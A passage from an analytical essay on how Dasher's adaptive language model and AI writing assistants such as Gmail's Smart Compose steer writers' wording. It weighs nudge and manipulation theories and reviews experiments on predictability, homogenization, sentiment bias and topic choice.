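After that, the writer's own past writing becomes the main influence, and "large" starts to rise above 60%. It reaches 67% only after more than a hundred times as many choices as the supplied text contains. For someone who writes 500 words a day and uses the pair as often as the supplied text does, the first stage lasts about a year and a half and the second about 36 years.

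For a phrase that occurs only five times in the supplied text, however, the writer reaches even odds after about 27 choices and 67% after about 600. So if Dasher steers its users at all, the supplied text probably goes on influencing their most common words for years, while their own past writing soon becomes the main influence on expressions peculiar to them. A program that gradually discounted old text would move faster through both stages, but it wouldn't necessarily predict any better. In the keyboard simulation Vertanen reports, discounting old words raised the savings only from 45.7% to 45.8%.

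### What real writing does to the model

The calculation assumes that the writer's preference never changes, that the same choice keeps coming up in the same context, and that nobody reacts to the result. Each of these assumptions is false to some degree.

Changes in a writer's preferences could weaken or strengthen the feedback loop. Many writers avoid a word they have just used, which makes repetition less likely. But a writer might also grow fond of a phrase by using it, and would then be more likely to use it again, just as the language model would assign it a higher probability. Practice also weakens the influence of the model's predictions by making the user faster.

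Dasher's model records only which letters have followed which, so it doesn't represent "big" and "large" as alternatives. A user who often writes "had a large" makes the l bigger after "had a", but this makes "large" only slightly easier to write after "these". Writing "had a lot" also makes the l after "had a" bigger. The loop should therefore be strongest for phrases that recur letter for letter, such as greetings and standard requests, and weak for a general preference for certain adjectives, because they appear in many different contexts.

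Readers interrupt the loop when they question or correct what someone writes. A colleague who doesn't understand "thx" will ask, and a thesis supervisor may cross out a repeated "it is important to note". Dasher learns from these reactions only if the writer then changes what they write. Private notes and quick messages get less of this correction than a thesis does.

### When easier access to one's own phrases is what users want

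As Dasher learns, the writer's own earlier choices replace other people's text as the influence on what they write. In the example, the 60/40 writer begins by choosing "large" 43% of the time and drifts towards 69%. Adding old documents to the training file, as the project recommends, skips the stage in which other people's text makes the writer choose "large" less often. If the writer replaced the supplied text with years of keyboard writing that favoured "large" by 60 to 40, they would choose "large" 65% of the time from the first day, even if Dasher learned nothing more. The training text would record their habit accurately, but Dasher would still exaggerate it by making "large" quicker to write.

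Most users would probably accept that trade-off. People want their own phrases within easy reach, and they lose very little by writing "large" slightly more often than they otherwise would. If Dasher never learned, their friends' names and private abbreviations would stay slow to write, and it would favour strangers' wording. Habit also makes familiar phrases easier for people who speak or type without predictions, so we can't compare Dasher users with versions of themselves unaffected by their past language.

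This defence works best where the user already knows what to write, because learning then saves time without changing the message. Someone who asks for the same thing several times a day wants the whole request to appear at once, and MacKay pointed out that for a user who repeats entire phrases, Dasher behaves like a phrase-completion device. Some evidence from phone keyboards suggests that people treat predictions this way. In a thesis on writing with AI, Florian Lehmann found that they use suggestions to complete and correct words, and put their own goals ahead of efficiency.

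When users decide on wording as they write, Dasher serves their preference if they would choose the same phrase with equally quick alternatives. The defence fails when a phrase is common in someone's file mainly because it was easy to write. Dasher counts "big" the same way whether the user wanted the word or chose it because it was closer, and after a few months the user may not be able to tell the difference either. In the lock-in example, "big" would appear far more often than "large" in the file of a writer who prefers "large".

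It could also fail for someone whose circumstances have changed. Beginners are slow, and people tend to keep messages short when every word is an effort. A user who spent the first months writing clipped requests would have trained Dasher to predict them, and might still find them easiest to write after becoming fast enough to say more. They could delete the early text from the file, but only if they realized the file was part of the reason.

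## Whether this is nudging, and what carries over to AI writing assistants

Most people who write with predictions use a phone or an email program rather than Dasher, and they can ignore the suggestions. If predictions do influence wording, "nudge", a term from behavioural economics, seems a natural name for that influence, though it fits some of these tools better than others. Even in Dasher, it describes only part of what the display does.

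### How phones and Gmail show predictions

A phone's suggestion bar usually shows three words above the keyboard, and the writer taps one to insert it. In *RE-AIMing Predictive Text*, Higgs, McCallum and colleagues (2021) point out that the bar is on by default. They call it a "text entry intervention" because they want researchers to evaluate it like a programme for changing behaviour, by asking whether it does more good than harm in real use. They found little research of that kind.

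Gmail's Smart Compose feature makes inline suggestions for continuing the sentence the user is typing. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, these follow the user's own writing style by default, and users who turn personalization off get generic suggestions instead. Personalization was already on by default in April 2019, and administrators could turn it off for a whole organization (Google, 2019).

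Gmail's Suggested Replies are complete answers that appear below an email. The user taps one, edits it if they want to, and sends it. Google promises that a reply will match the tone and style of the user's past emails. The company made the feature free in January 2026 (9to5Google, 2026), though according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, it is available on personal accounts only in English and only in the United States. A third feature, Help me write, drafts a whole email from a short prompt. In May, Google (2026) announced that these drafts would imitate the user's past emails too, and would draw information from their Gmail and stored documents.

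Like Dasher, Gmail learns from what its user has already written. Users can edit the file Dasher learns from, while Smart Compose lets them switch between personalized and generic suggestions. Google promises that nobody else, including an administrator, can see a user's personalized suggestions. Dasher learns only which letters tend to follow which, whereas Help me write can look up information to put in an email, such as the date of a meeting.

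### What counts as a nudge

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) gives the usual definition of a nudge, which is any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". For example, putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't.

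Dasher doesn't forbid any word or charge money for it, but some words take longer to write than others. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that hiding candy in an obscure corner makes it take more effort to choose, but they still count this as a nudge if the effort is small. By that rule, Dasher nudges the expert mouse user, who loses 0.7 seconds by choosing a word that carries four extra bits. It's hard to say the same of the people who steered by brain signals and would lose 19 seconds, even though both groups could be looking at an identical screen.

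Hansen (2016) complains about this vagueness in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, asking where the line is if a 5-cent charge for a plastic bag is a nudge and a 5-dollar charge isn't. He follows the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in counting time and trouble as incentives alongside money, so an influence that works by changing any of these is not a nudge. He takes from Thaler and Sunstein the guiding principle that a nudge changes what real people do even though an "Econ", an imaginary being who always chooses rationally, would ignore it.

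An Econ, meaning a perfectly rational agent, would take into account the extra seconds that some words take in Dasher. The writer in the choice model, who weighs a liking for "large" against the time it takes to write, behaves much like an Econ whose choices are slightly random. On Hansen's definition, then, the extra time is an incentive rather than a nudge. Showing words on the screen is more like a nudge, because an Econ already knows every word in the language and would never write "objective" merely because it was in view. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't tell which matters more.

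The same goes for the other tools. The suggestion bar saves some typing, which an Econ would welcome, and it also shows three words to a writer who might have thought of a different one. By Thaler and Sunstein's looser definition, the bar, the inline suggestion and the one-tap reply are all better examples of nudges than Dasher is, because they make typing your own words no harder.

Hansen also distinguishes nudges from facts and arguments. These tools don't normally give a reason to prefer their suggestions, so they don't persuade in that sense. But a writer may accept a suggested sentence because they judge it better than the one they had in mind. This still counts as steering, because the prediction caused the change, but it is more like taking a colleague's advice than choosing a dish because it is nearest.

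### Whether someone has to intend it

Thaler and Sunstein allow for nudges that nobody planned. In their example, an employer pays staff every two weeks instead of monthly. The staff save more because two months of the year now contain three paydays, which surprises the employer. On this view, Dasher can nudge people towards "big" even though MacKay only wanted them to write faster.

Hansen disagrees. He defines a nudge as an "attempt" to influence people, partly because accidents and deliberate interventions raise different ethical questions. Under this definition, neither Dasher's influence on wording nor most ordinary suggestions would be nudges. Google wants people to use its suggested replies, but presumably doesn't mind whether they write "Sounds good" or "That works for me".

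Intention matters for deciding who is responsible for a change in the text, but not for whether the text changes. Kenneth Arnold, whose thesis appeared in the previous section, distinguishes three sources of bias in suggestions, which is more useful for deciding responsibility than a yes-or-no answer.

The first is inherent in the interaction. A predictive system shows the words it rates most likely, which favours them over surprising words even when its data are good. Dasher has this bias by design, in the sizes of its boxes.

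Bias can also come from the training data and the algorithm, without anyone choosing it. Arnold trained a phrase predictor on restaurant reviews, using equal numbers at each star rating so that praise wouldn't dominate. He then had people compare its predictions with what reviewers had written at the same points. They judged the predictions more positive, especially at the start of a sentence. The text supplied with Dasher can introduce similar accidental biases.

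Finally, a designer can introduce a bias on purpose. Higgs and colleagues identify three points where this could happen: before the user's text reaches the language model, during the model's training, and when choosing which outputs to show. Writers ignore suggestions that seem irrelevant, so Arnold simulated a system that learned from records of accepted and rejected suggestions. He found that a designer could use these records to slant suggestions while keeping them acceptable. In the slides *Predictive Text Biases Writers*, Arnold added that large platforms have plenty of these records, but the only public ones were from his own project.

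A company can knowingly keep a bias it never intended. If it reads Arnold's results and leaves its suggestions unchanged, it may still not want restaurant reviews to be more positive, but it can no longer claim to be unaware of the effect.

Designers can't escape the problem by aiming for neutrality. In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, one option is to arrange the food so that the children pick what they would choose on their own, but what they choose depends on the arrangement. An adaptive Dasher is similarly meant to give the most room to what its user would write anyway, and the same difficulty arises when its display has influenced the text it learns from.

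Giving every character an equal box wouldn't be neutral either. With 26 letters and a space, each character would take log₂ 27 = 4.8 bits instead of the usual 2, and writing time would depend only on length. "Large" has two more letters than "big", so it would take 9.5 bits more, or 3.8 seconds for the breath user. When the model gives "big" four times the probability of "large", "large" takes only 2 bits more, or 0.8 seconds. Removing the predictions would therefore increase the advantage of "big". An ordinary keyboard also favours "big", which takes two fewer keypresses.

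### Influence that adapts, and influence that hides

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudges that keep adjusting to the person they act on. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but the hump is the same for an ambulance as for any other car, while the app changes the route when a driver misses a turn. Predictive text adjusts like the app, because when a writer uses an unexpected word, the next predictions start from that word.

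Yeung's full definition of a hypernudge includes more than this. A hypernudge changes a person's options in response to their behaviour, sends data back to its designer, adjusts to trends across the whole population, and pushes people in directions the designer prefers. Dasher does only the first, learning from one user and storing what it learns in that user's file. Gmail comes closer, since Google personalizes the suggestions and is well placed to study how millions of people respond to them. But matching a user's style isn't evidence that Gmail pushes writers in directions Google prefers.

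Manipulation is a more serious charge. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend an influential view that manipulation is hidden influence. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes this as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Dasher doesn't seem manipulative on this view, because its boxes are in plain sight and its inventors explained what sets their size. The hardest case is the user whose early, clipped messages still shape the predictions years later. That influence is well hidden, but there is no manipulator, and Klenk doubts that unintended influence can be manipulation even when it is covert.

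Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view. He borrows the example of a father who openly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, because he knows guilt will make her cancel. This looks like manipulation with nothing concealed. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, so whether someone was manipulated depends on how alert they were. He proposes instead that manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it.

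Suppose a company slants its suggestions so that people write kinder reviews of restaurants that advertise with it. If the company keeps this secret, it is manipulation on both views. If the company clearly tells every user, the influence is no longer hidden, but it still meets Klenk's definition, because a ready-made sentence of praise gives the writer no reason to think the food was good. If the same sentence appears because of an accident in the training data, as in Arnold's experiment, it is not manipulation on either view.

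| | Nudge (Thaler and Sunstein) | Nudge (Hansen) | Hypernudge (Yeung) | Manipulation as hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasher | For fast users | No, nobody is trying to change the wording | Only in learning from its user | No |
| Three-word bar | Yes | Only if someone wants particular words written | Only in part, if it learns | Only if someone conceals a slant |
| Inline suggestion | Yes | Only if someone wants particular phrases written | Closer, if personalized | Only if someone conceals a slant |
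| One-tap reply | Yes | Only if someone wants particular answers sent | Closer, if personalized | Only if someone conceals a slant |

Filling in the last column takes evidence about what the company was trying to do. An experiment can show that suggestions steer writers, but looking at the screen or at what people write isn't enough to show that the company manipulates them.

### The argument from Dasher to assistants

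Blackwell's worry about Dasher running on GPT-3 suggests an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Dasher makes likely text easier to write.
2. Writers choose easier text more often than they otherwise would.
3. AI writing assistants also make likely text easier to write.
4. So AI writing assistants steer writers towards likely text.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. The second is plausible for wording that a writer hasn't settled on, but it hasn't been tested with Dasher, so the evidence has to come from people using other tools.

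The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and neither involves Dasher. For now, Dasher gives "easier" an exact meaning and suggests that any effect should be largest among slow writers and when people haven't decided on their wording.

Suggestions often fail to save time, so premise 3 is less obvious than it looks. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Quinn and Zhai, in which attending to suggestions on a phone slowed people down on average. Arnold found that phrase suggestions left overall typing speed about the same, apparently because reading them took about as long as the taps they saved.

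Even a tool that slows people down overall can make one wording easier to enter than another. A writer has already read a suggestion by the time they decide whether to accept it. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 12 seconds to type a 40-character sentence. If accepting a suggested sentence takes one second, typing their own takes 11 seconds longer. In Dasher, the expert mouse user would take 11 seconds longer to write one wording than another if its information content under the language model were 63 bits higher.

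In the choice model, a writer who is as impatient and consistent as the breath user, and has no preference between the two sentences, would accept the suggestion practically every time. That seems right, since few people would type out a sentence when an equally good one was already there. The model can't predict how often a writer is indifferent between two whole sentences, but it is probably less often than between two adjectives.

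Predictive text can also steer people into leaving words out. Arnold's slides distinguish a "substitution nudge", in which the writer takes a suggested word in place of their own, from a "skip-nudge", in which the writer takes a suggestion for a later word and drops the word before it. For example, someone captioning a photo may have typed "a" and be about to type "red bus". If the suggestion bar offers "bus", it is quickest to tap it and leave out "red". In Arnold's captioning experiment, the bar offered a shortcut like this at least once in 69% of captions, and "red" and "white" were among the words that could most often be skipped this way. The same could happen in Dasher, where the box for "bus" may be legible while the box for "red" is still too small to read.

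### Where assistants differ from Dasher

Dasher shows dozens of continuations at once, in alphabetical order. A likely word gets a bigger box but keeps its place, so a writer who wants "large" knows where to look. An inline assistant usually shows one continuation with no alternatives, which should make the suggestion more influential when it appears. But Arnold notes that several systems, including Smart Compose, hide their suggestions when the model isn't confident. The assistant doesn't influence the writer at those points, whereas Dasher makes some letters easier to select than others at every step. An assistant's influence is therefore likely to be uneven, and strongest in passages that were already routine.

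Dasher and AI assistants also differ in how much they predict. In ordinary text, a Dasher user can read about three letters ahead, while an assistant can propose a claim. In one two-star restaurant review, Arnold's system predicted "It was my first time" at a point where the reviewer had originally written "The problem is that portions". A writer who accepted that prediction would change the subject and drop a complaint. A one-tap reply can settle whether its sender goes to a meeting, and a draft from Help me write supplies the order of the points as well as the sentences. A draft is also a kind of default, and Thaler and Sunstein stress how often people stick with defaults.

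This doesn't make the influence stronger in every case. The reviewer knows whether it was their first visit, so a false claim is easier to catch than an unwanted adjective. Writers are most likely to accept a large suggestion when it is true, harmless and not quite what they would have bothered to say. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can also change opinions.

"Likely" also means something different for Dasher and for AI assistants. Dasher's probabilities come from counting letters. Large language models are first trained to predict text too, but developers usually train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better. A reply can then be likely because raters preferred it, even if few people write that way. If raters favour politeness, for example, the suggestions may be more polite than the average email. This falls somewhere between Arnold's emergent and deliberate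 biases, since the developers chose to train for preferred answers but probably had no view on most of the phrases that resulted. Premise 3 should therefore say that assistants make it easier to write the wording their models make most likely, which may not be the most common wording.

One company's preferences can also reach many writers. Yeung observes that a speed hump slows one or two cars at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of users at once. People who use Dasher for years end up with different models, whereas users of the same AI assistant share most of theirs unless personalization makes them differ.

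Dasher compares least favourably with AI writing assistants on opting out. Its users can't enter a letter without going through the model, and a version with equal boxes would take them more than twice as long. Someone typing an email can ignore a suggestion and lose only the moment it took to read, or turn the feature off and type as fast as before. This easy opt-out considerably weakens the argument as applied to assistants, but it helps less if a suggestion can influence someone who reads it and then types their own sentence. Turning off personalization in Smart Compose wouldn't prevent that, since generic suggestions still appear as the user types.

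## Whether suggestions change wording

The effect of suggestions is easier to study than Dasher's because an experimenter can turn suggestions off. People choose what to write, and the experimenter compares texts written with and without suggestions. Either the same people write under both conditions, or the experimenter randomly assigns each person to one. A consistent difference between the texts then comes from the suggestions rather than the writers. There is no such experiment on Dasher to draw on, so the evidence here comes from phone keyboards and AI writing assistants.

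### Photo captions with and without predictions

The captioning experiment from the previous section is one of the cleanest tests of whether suggestions change wording. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people caption twelve photos each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three predicted words for four of the photos and never showed them for another four. For the remaining four, it showed them only when the language model was fairly confident, a setting meant to hide them about half the time. The model was trained on captions of other photos and had no access to the photo being captioned.

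The researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have put it among its three suggestions before the writer entered the first letter. This measure didn't depend on how the writer entered the word, so they could fairly compare all the captions, including those written without suggestions.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.62 | 7.93 | 6.69 |
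| Always | 13.86 | 8.31 | 5.55 |
| Only when confident | 13.36 | 7.53 | 5.83 |

With suggestions always on, captions had 1.14 fewer unpredicted words (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60) and were about three quarters of a word shorter. The small rise in predictable words could be due to chance. People wrote 119 predictable words for every 100 unpredicted ones without suggestions, and 150 with them. These odds rose by about a quarter, much less than the doubling in the invented example of "big" and "large", but they average over many words that the photo largely determined.

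Writers seem to have both dropped and replaced words. Of the words that suggestions encouraged people to skip, 41% were predictable. If people skipped words in that proportion, they dropped about 0.75 words and replaced about 0.7 per caption on average. Adjectives account for a good part of this. Captions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives when suggestions were always on, and nearly half of the missing ones were colours. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested.

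Effort can explain the replacements, since tapping "man" is quicker than typing "hitter", but it explains the dropped words less well. Leaving "green" out of "a green tennis court" saves six taps on a keyboard without suggestions. It still saves six at most when "tennis" is already in the bar, so the bar gives no extra reason to skip it. Arnold and colleagues similarly argue that people who only wanted to save effort would have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but participants wrote their longest captions then. The difference is that the bar shows the noun when the writer is about to type the adjective. If Dasher users behave the same way, their wording may depend less on how long a word takes to write than on which words are big enough to read.

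The experiment may well overstate how much an ordinary phone's suggestions affect writing. The model was unusually accurate on this task, predicting the next word correctly 46% of the time. The keyboard had no autocorrect, which gave people another reason to tap whole words. When 48 participants ignored the suggestions in a practice round, the program encouraged them to repeat the round and use the suggestions. However, people left out details even though the researchers promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions. In his thesis, Arnold also found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did.

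### Suggestions with a slant

Two years earlier, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, varied the content of suggestions rather than their presence. Thirty-eight people each reviewed four restaurants or similar places they knew, on a keyboard that offered whole phrases. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. It generated 400 candidates at a time and swapped in the more positive or more negative ones, provided they were at least 0.37 times as likely as the phrases they replaced. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that people would treat them as a way to save time and not as advice.

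Raters scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference is about three quarters of the effect of one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content didn't change significantly, but this was a weak test because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average. The experiment shows that which suggestions people see affects what they write. It doesn't show how far either set moved them from what they would have written alone, because nobody wrote without suggestions. One participant said the shortcuts "definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that".

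Both experiments used small, old models. The review keyboard's model counted sequences of up to five words, much as Dasher's counts letters. In a newer study of single-word suggestions, *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories, some with no suggestions and some with a phone-style bar that either followed gender stereotypes (a doctor who is "he") or reversed them. Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference. Reversed ones led to more unconventional stories in some scenarios, but writers overrode them much more often, and conventional stories were never in the minority. When most writers already lean toward a stereotype, suggestions that follow it can change little, so their effect is hard to detect. The null result does show that writers with a strong expectation mostly keep to it, but not that the bar has no influence.

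### Different writers, more similar texts

Homogenization, in which different writers' texts become more alike, can't be detected from a single text. An essay can seem distinctive on its own but resemble others on the same subject.

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. They randomly assigned some of them to write with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four subjects: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Each suggestion was at most ten words, and writers pressed Tab to accept it. On average, suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

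The researchers used a program to turn each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the similarity of pairs of lists on a scale where 1 means that both point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less. Similarity between the two countries' essays rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions, and by 0.12 when only the Americans had them. The significance tests call for some caution because they treat thousands of pairs as independent, though only 118 people wrote the essays.

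Suggestions also made it harder for a program to tell Indian and American writers apart. The researchers trained the program to guess from the numbers which group had written each essay. It was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, slightly above the 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

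The essays on Diwali illustrate the change. One Indian who wrote without suggestions described worshipping "goddess Laxmi along with my family" and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another typed "My favorite festival is Di", accepted a suggestion that supplied "Diwali because of", and went on to mention lights, sweets and "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Similarly, writing about biryani without suggestions included nutmeg and the Malabar style, while writing with them referred to "rich flavors and spices". The two Diwali essays are by different people, so the second writer might not have mentioned Lakshmi even without suggestions. But Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of detail in the unaided essays and found it lacking in the others.

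The effect of suggestions also depends on the model that produces them. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 is a base model, without InstructGPT's further training on people's judgements. When writing with a model, participants could press tab to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion.

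The researchers scored each essay by its average similarity to the others on its topic:

homogenization of an essay = sum of its similarities to the other essays / number of other essays

They applied this to summaries of the essays' main points, using a measure based on shared sequences of words, and averaged the scores over each group. They also counted how often five-word phrases recurred.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
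|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text from the model | None | 36% | 32% |
| Average homogenization | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word phrases that repeat an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in the other two groups. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone, although GPT-3 supplied slightly more of the text than InstructGPT did. This may be because InstructGPT's five suggestions were nearly twice as similar to one another as GPT-3's were (last row). Training on people's judgements tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so different writers get much the same suggestions.

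Dasher's letter-counting model has had no such training either, but the null result for GPT-3 comes from varied suggestions and may not apply to Dasher. Padmakumar and He set both models to pick continuations with a good deal of randomness, so GPT-3 often offered text that was far from the most likely. Suggestion bars and Dasher favour the most likely text, and a base model that always showed the most likely continuation could still make writers more alike.

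### Trials with newer models

Most of the newer trials test chat assistants, which write whole drafts on request, instead of inline suggestions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera, half of them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The texts written with AI were more alike on most measures, even though the story writers had planned their stories before they got access to the assistant.

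The assistant's own drafts were much more alike than the texts people submitted. Many of its stories opened with some version of "I woke up". Participants edited the drafts or asked for changes, which restored much of the lost variety but not all of it. Participants rewarded for originality produced more varied texts than those rewarded for quality. The difference was clear for the pitches but not statistically significant for the stories. People with more experience of AI relied on it more, and their texts were more alike.

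Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 55 of 100 people access to a chat assistant for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users' essays clustered together, while light users' essays stayed close to those people wrote alone. The participants chose how much to use the assistant, so heavy users may have differed from the start. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) partly avoids this problem by varying the tool people used to write emails on phones. The emails were less diverse with AI than without it, especially when the AI generated the whole reply instead of helping sentence by sentence.

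These results replicate the homogenization that Padmakumar and He found, with better models and fewer limits on how people used them. They are weaker evidence about inline suggestions, because a person who asks for a draft has already decided to let the assistant choose most of the words.

### Accepting a suggestion and merely reading it

A suggestion can change a text when the writer accepts it, but reading and rejecting one can also change what the writer types next.

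Padmakumar and He had a record of whether the person or the model entered each character, which is needed to separate accepted suggestions from changes in what people write themselves. The five-word phrases that people typed themselves were about equally varied whether they wrote alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT, and nearly all the extra repetition was in text supplied by InstructGPT. The main points that people contributed themselves were also no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. Homogenization in that experiment therefore came mostly from accepted text.

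This is the best evidence on the question, but five-word phrases are a coarse measure. They would miss cases where a writer borrowed one adjective from a rejected suggestion, or dropped a point after seeing a different one. The two effects are also harder to separate once a writer accepts a suggestion. After "Diwali because of", the next words have to be something to like about Diwali, even if the writer types every letter of them.

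The caption experiment can't separate the effects because it compared finished captions. Some of the missing words fit neither description neatly. For example, a writer who taps "tennis" and leaves out "green" has accepted one word and omitted another that the keyboard never offered to replace. Agarwal and colleagues logged every suggestion but also compared whole texts. Their logs do show how much unaccepted text people saw. Participants accepted 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions. Most of the rest disappeared within half a second as the writer kept typing, and were probably unread. About 3,300 rejected suggestions stayed up for longer, more than twice the number accepted.

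Welzel and Vincent (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026) wanted to study how AI text influences writing when people don't copy it word for word. Forty-seven people wrote about an O. Henry short story, with an AI text beside the editor for some of the tasks. Two answers to the same question will resemble each other anyway, so the researchers compared every response with the AI text, whether or not the participant had seen it. Seeing the text led to slightly more overlap in wording but no significant increase in similarity of meaning. However, participants could retype phrases from the AI text, so the extra overlap may include copying.

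Merely reading suggestions may influence people. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* describes an experiment in which slanted suggestions shifted opinions even among people who used none of them. A cleaner test of the effect on wording would show writers suggestions they cannot insert, so that any consistent change in what they typed would have to come from reading.

### Words that spread into speech

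If reading AI text affects wording, the effect might outlast the reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research in which words that ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. "Delve" is the best-known example. People don't accept suggestions in the middle of a conversation, so this looks like influence that doesn't depend on accepting them.

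But word counts across a population don't show who used an assistant or how a particular speaker picked up a word. Someone may say "delve" after reading ChatGPT's answers, hearing a colleague use it, or rehearsing a talk that ChatGPT drafted. Some words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT caused the rise, people may have learned the words from its answers, which would be little evidence about the effect of suggestions at the cursor.

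*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made texts more uniform while leaving their core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of the author's native language in research abstracts. The traces are weaker in abstracts from after large language models became common, and weaker still after a model rewrites the abstracts. The researchers treat the effect of rewriting as an upper bound because real authors don't run every abstract through the same model. They did not test the indirect influence of reading AI text.

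### Whether the changed text is simply better

Shorter captions and more similar essays may just be better. If so, the suggestions would still have steered the writing, but there would be good reason not to mind.

The caption experiment gives this objection some support. The instructions encouraged people to be concise, and captions written with suggestions were less likely to contain typing errors. The more predictable of two captions for the same beach photo reads "a family of three on the beach flying kites together", while the other mentions five kites in the air and "a man in a red shirt and two children". The predictable caption is better prose, but the other would be more useful to someone who couldn't see the photo. Arnold and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge the captions, so their results don't show which kind people would prefer.

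Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the Indian essays had moved towards the American ones because the suggestions corrected the Indian writers' English. If so, grammatical errors should have fallen most among the Indians. A grammar checker found similar reductions in both groups, and the reduction among the Indians wasn't statistically significant. Correction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the change, but more idiomatic phrasing, which a grammar checker wouldn't count, still could.

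The loss also matters more in some texts than in others. The most common suggestions for the leave email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". Stock phrases like these probably helped to make Indian and American emails hard to tell apart, but a boss reading the email for the dates is unlikely to mind. The Diwali essays, however, lost information that the question had asked for about how the writer's family celebrates.

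Writers sometimes prefer the suggested version to their own. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026) said "I may not have framed it in the same way" but accepted the suggestion because it read so well. Graders can also prefer writing produced with AI help. In the trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the treated students' essays scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for style and clarity in both sessions, but their organization clearly improved in only one.

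None of this conflicts with homogenization, which is about how similar texts are to each other, not how good each one is. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports Doshi and Hauser's finding that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but the set of stories more alike. Conversely, Jo and Raghavan found that people they rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts, which scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Among texts of similar quality, those written for originality were still more varied, so lower quality didn't fully explain the extra variety.

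## Whether suggestions change content and opinions

Suggestions can change the phrasing of a text without changing what it says. They can also change its topic, the position it takes, or what the writer believes. For example, someone writing about social media might write about teenagers' mental health rather than about keeping in touch with relatives. They might conclude that social media does more harm than good when they would otherwise have concluded the opposite, and they might still hold that view when asked about it afterwards.

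Suggestions could change what people write about, the opinions they express, or the opinions they hold, and one change can happen without the others. A writer can describe their hobbies instead of their job without taking a position on anything, and people sometimes write sentences they only half believe. Researchers have tested for all three changes, but again only with AI writing assistants, not Dasher.

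### What people write about

Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a website for hosting travellers. The researchers had trained three copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences by Airbnb hosts. One copy mostly suggested sentences about hobbies and interests, another about work and education, and the third about hospitality. Each participant wrote with one copy and didn't know it favoured a topic.

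| Average words written about | Hobby suggestions | Work suggestions | Hospitality suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People with work suggestions wrote more than twice as much about their work as people with other suggestions. The suggestions made less difference to how much people wrote about hospitality, probably because anyone addressing future guests will write about hosting them. Everyone in the experiment had suggestions, so the figures don't show what people would have written without them. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each participant had used, which could have influenced how they sorted borderline sentences.

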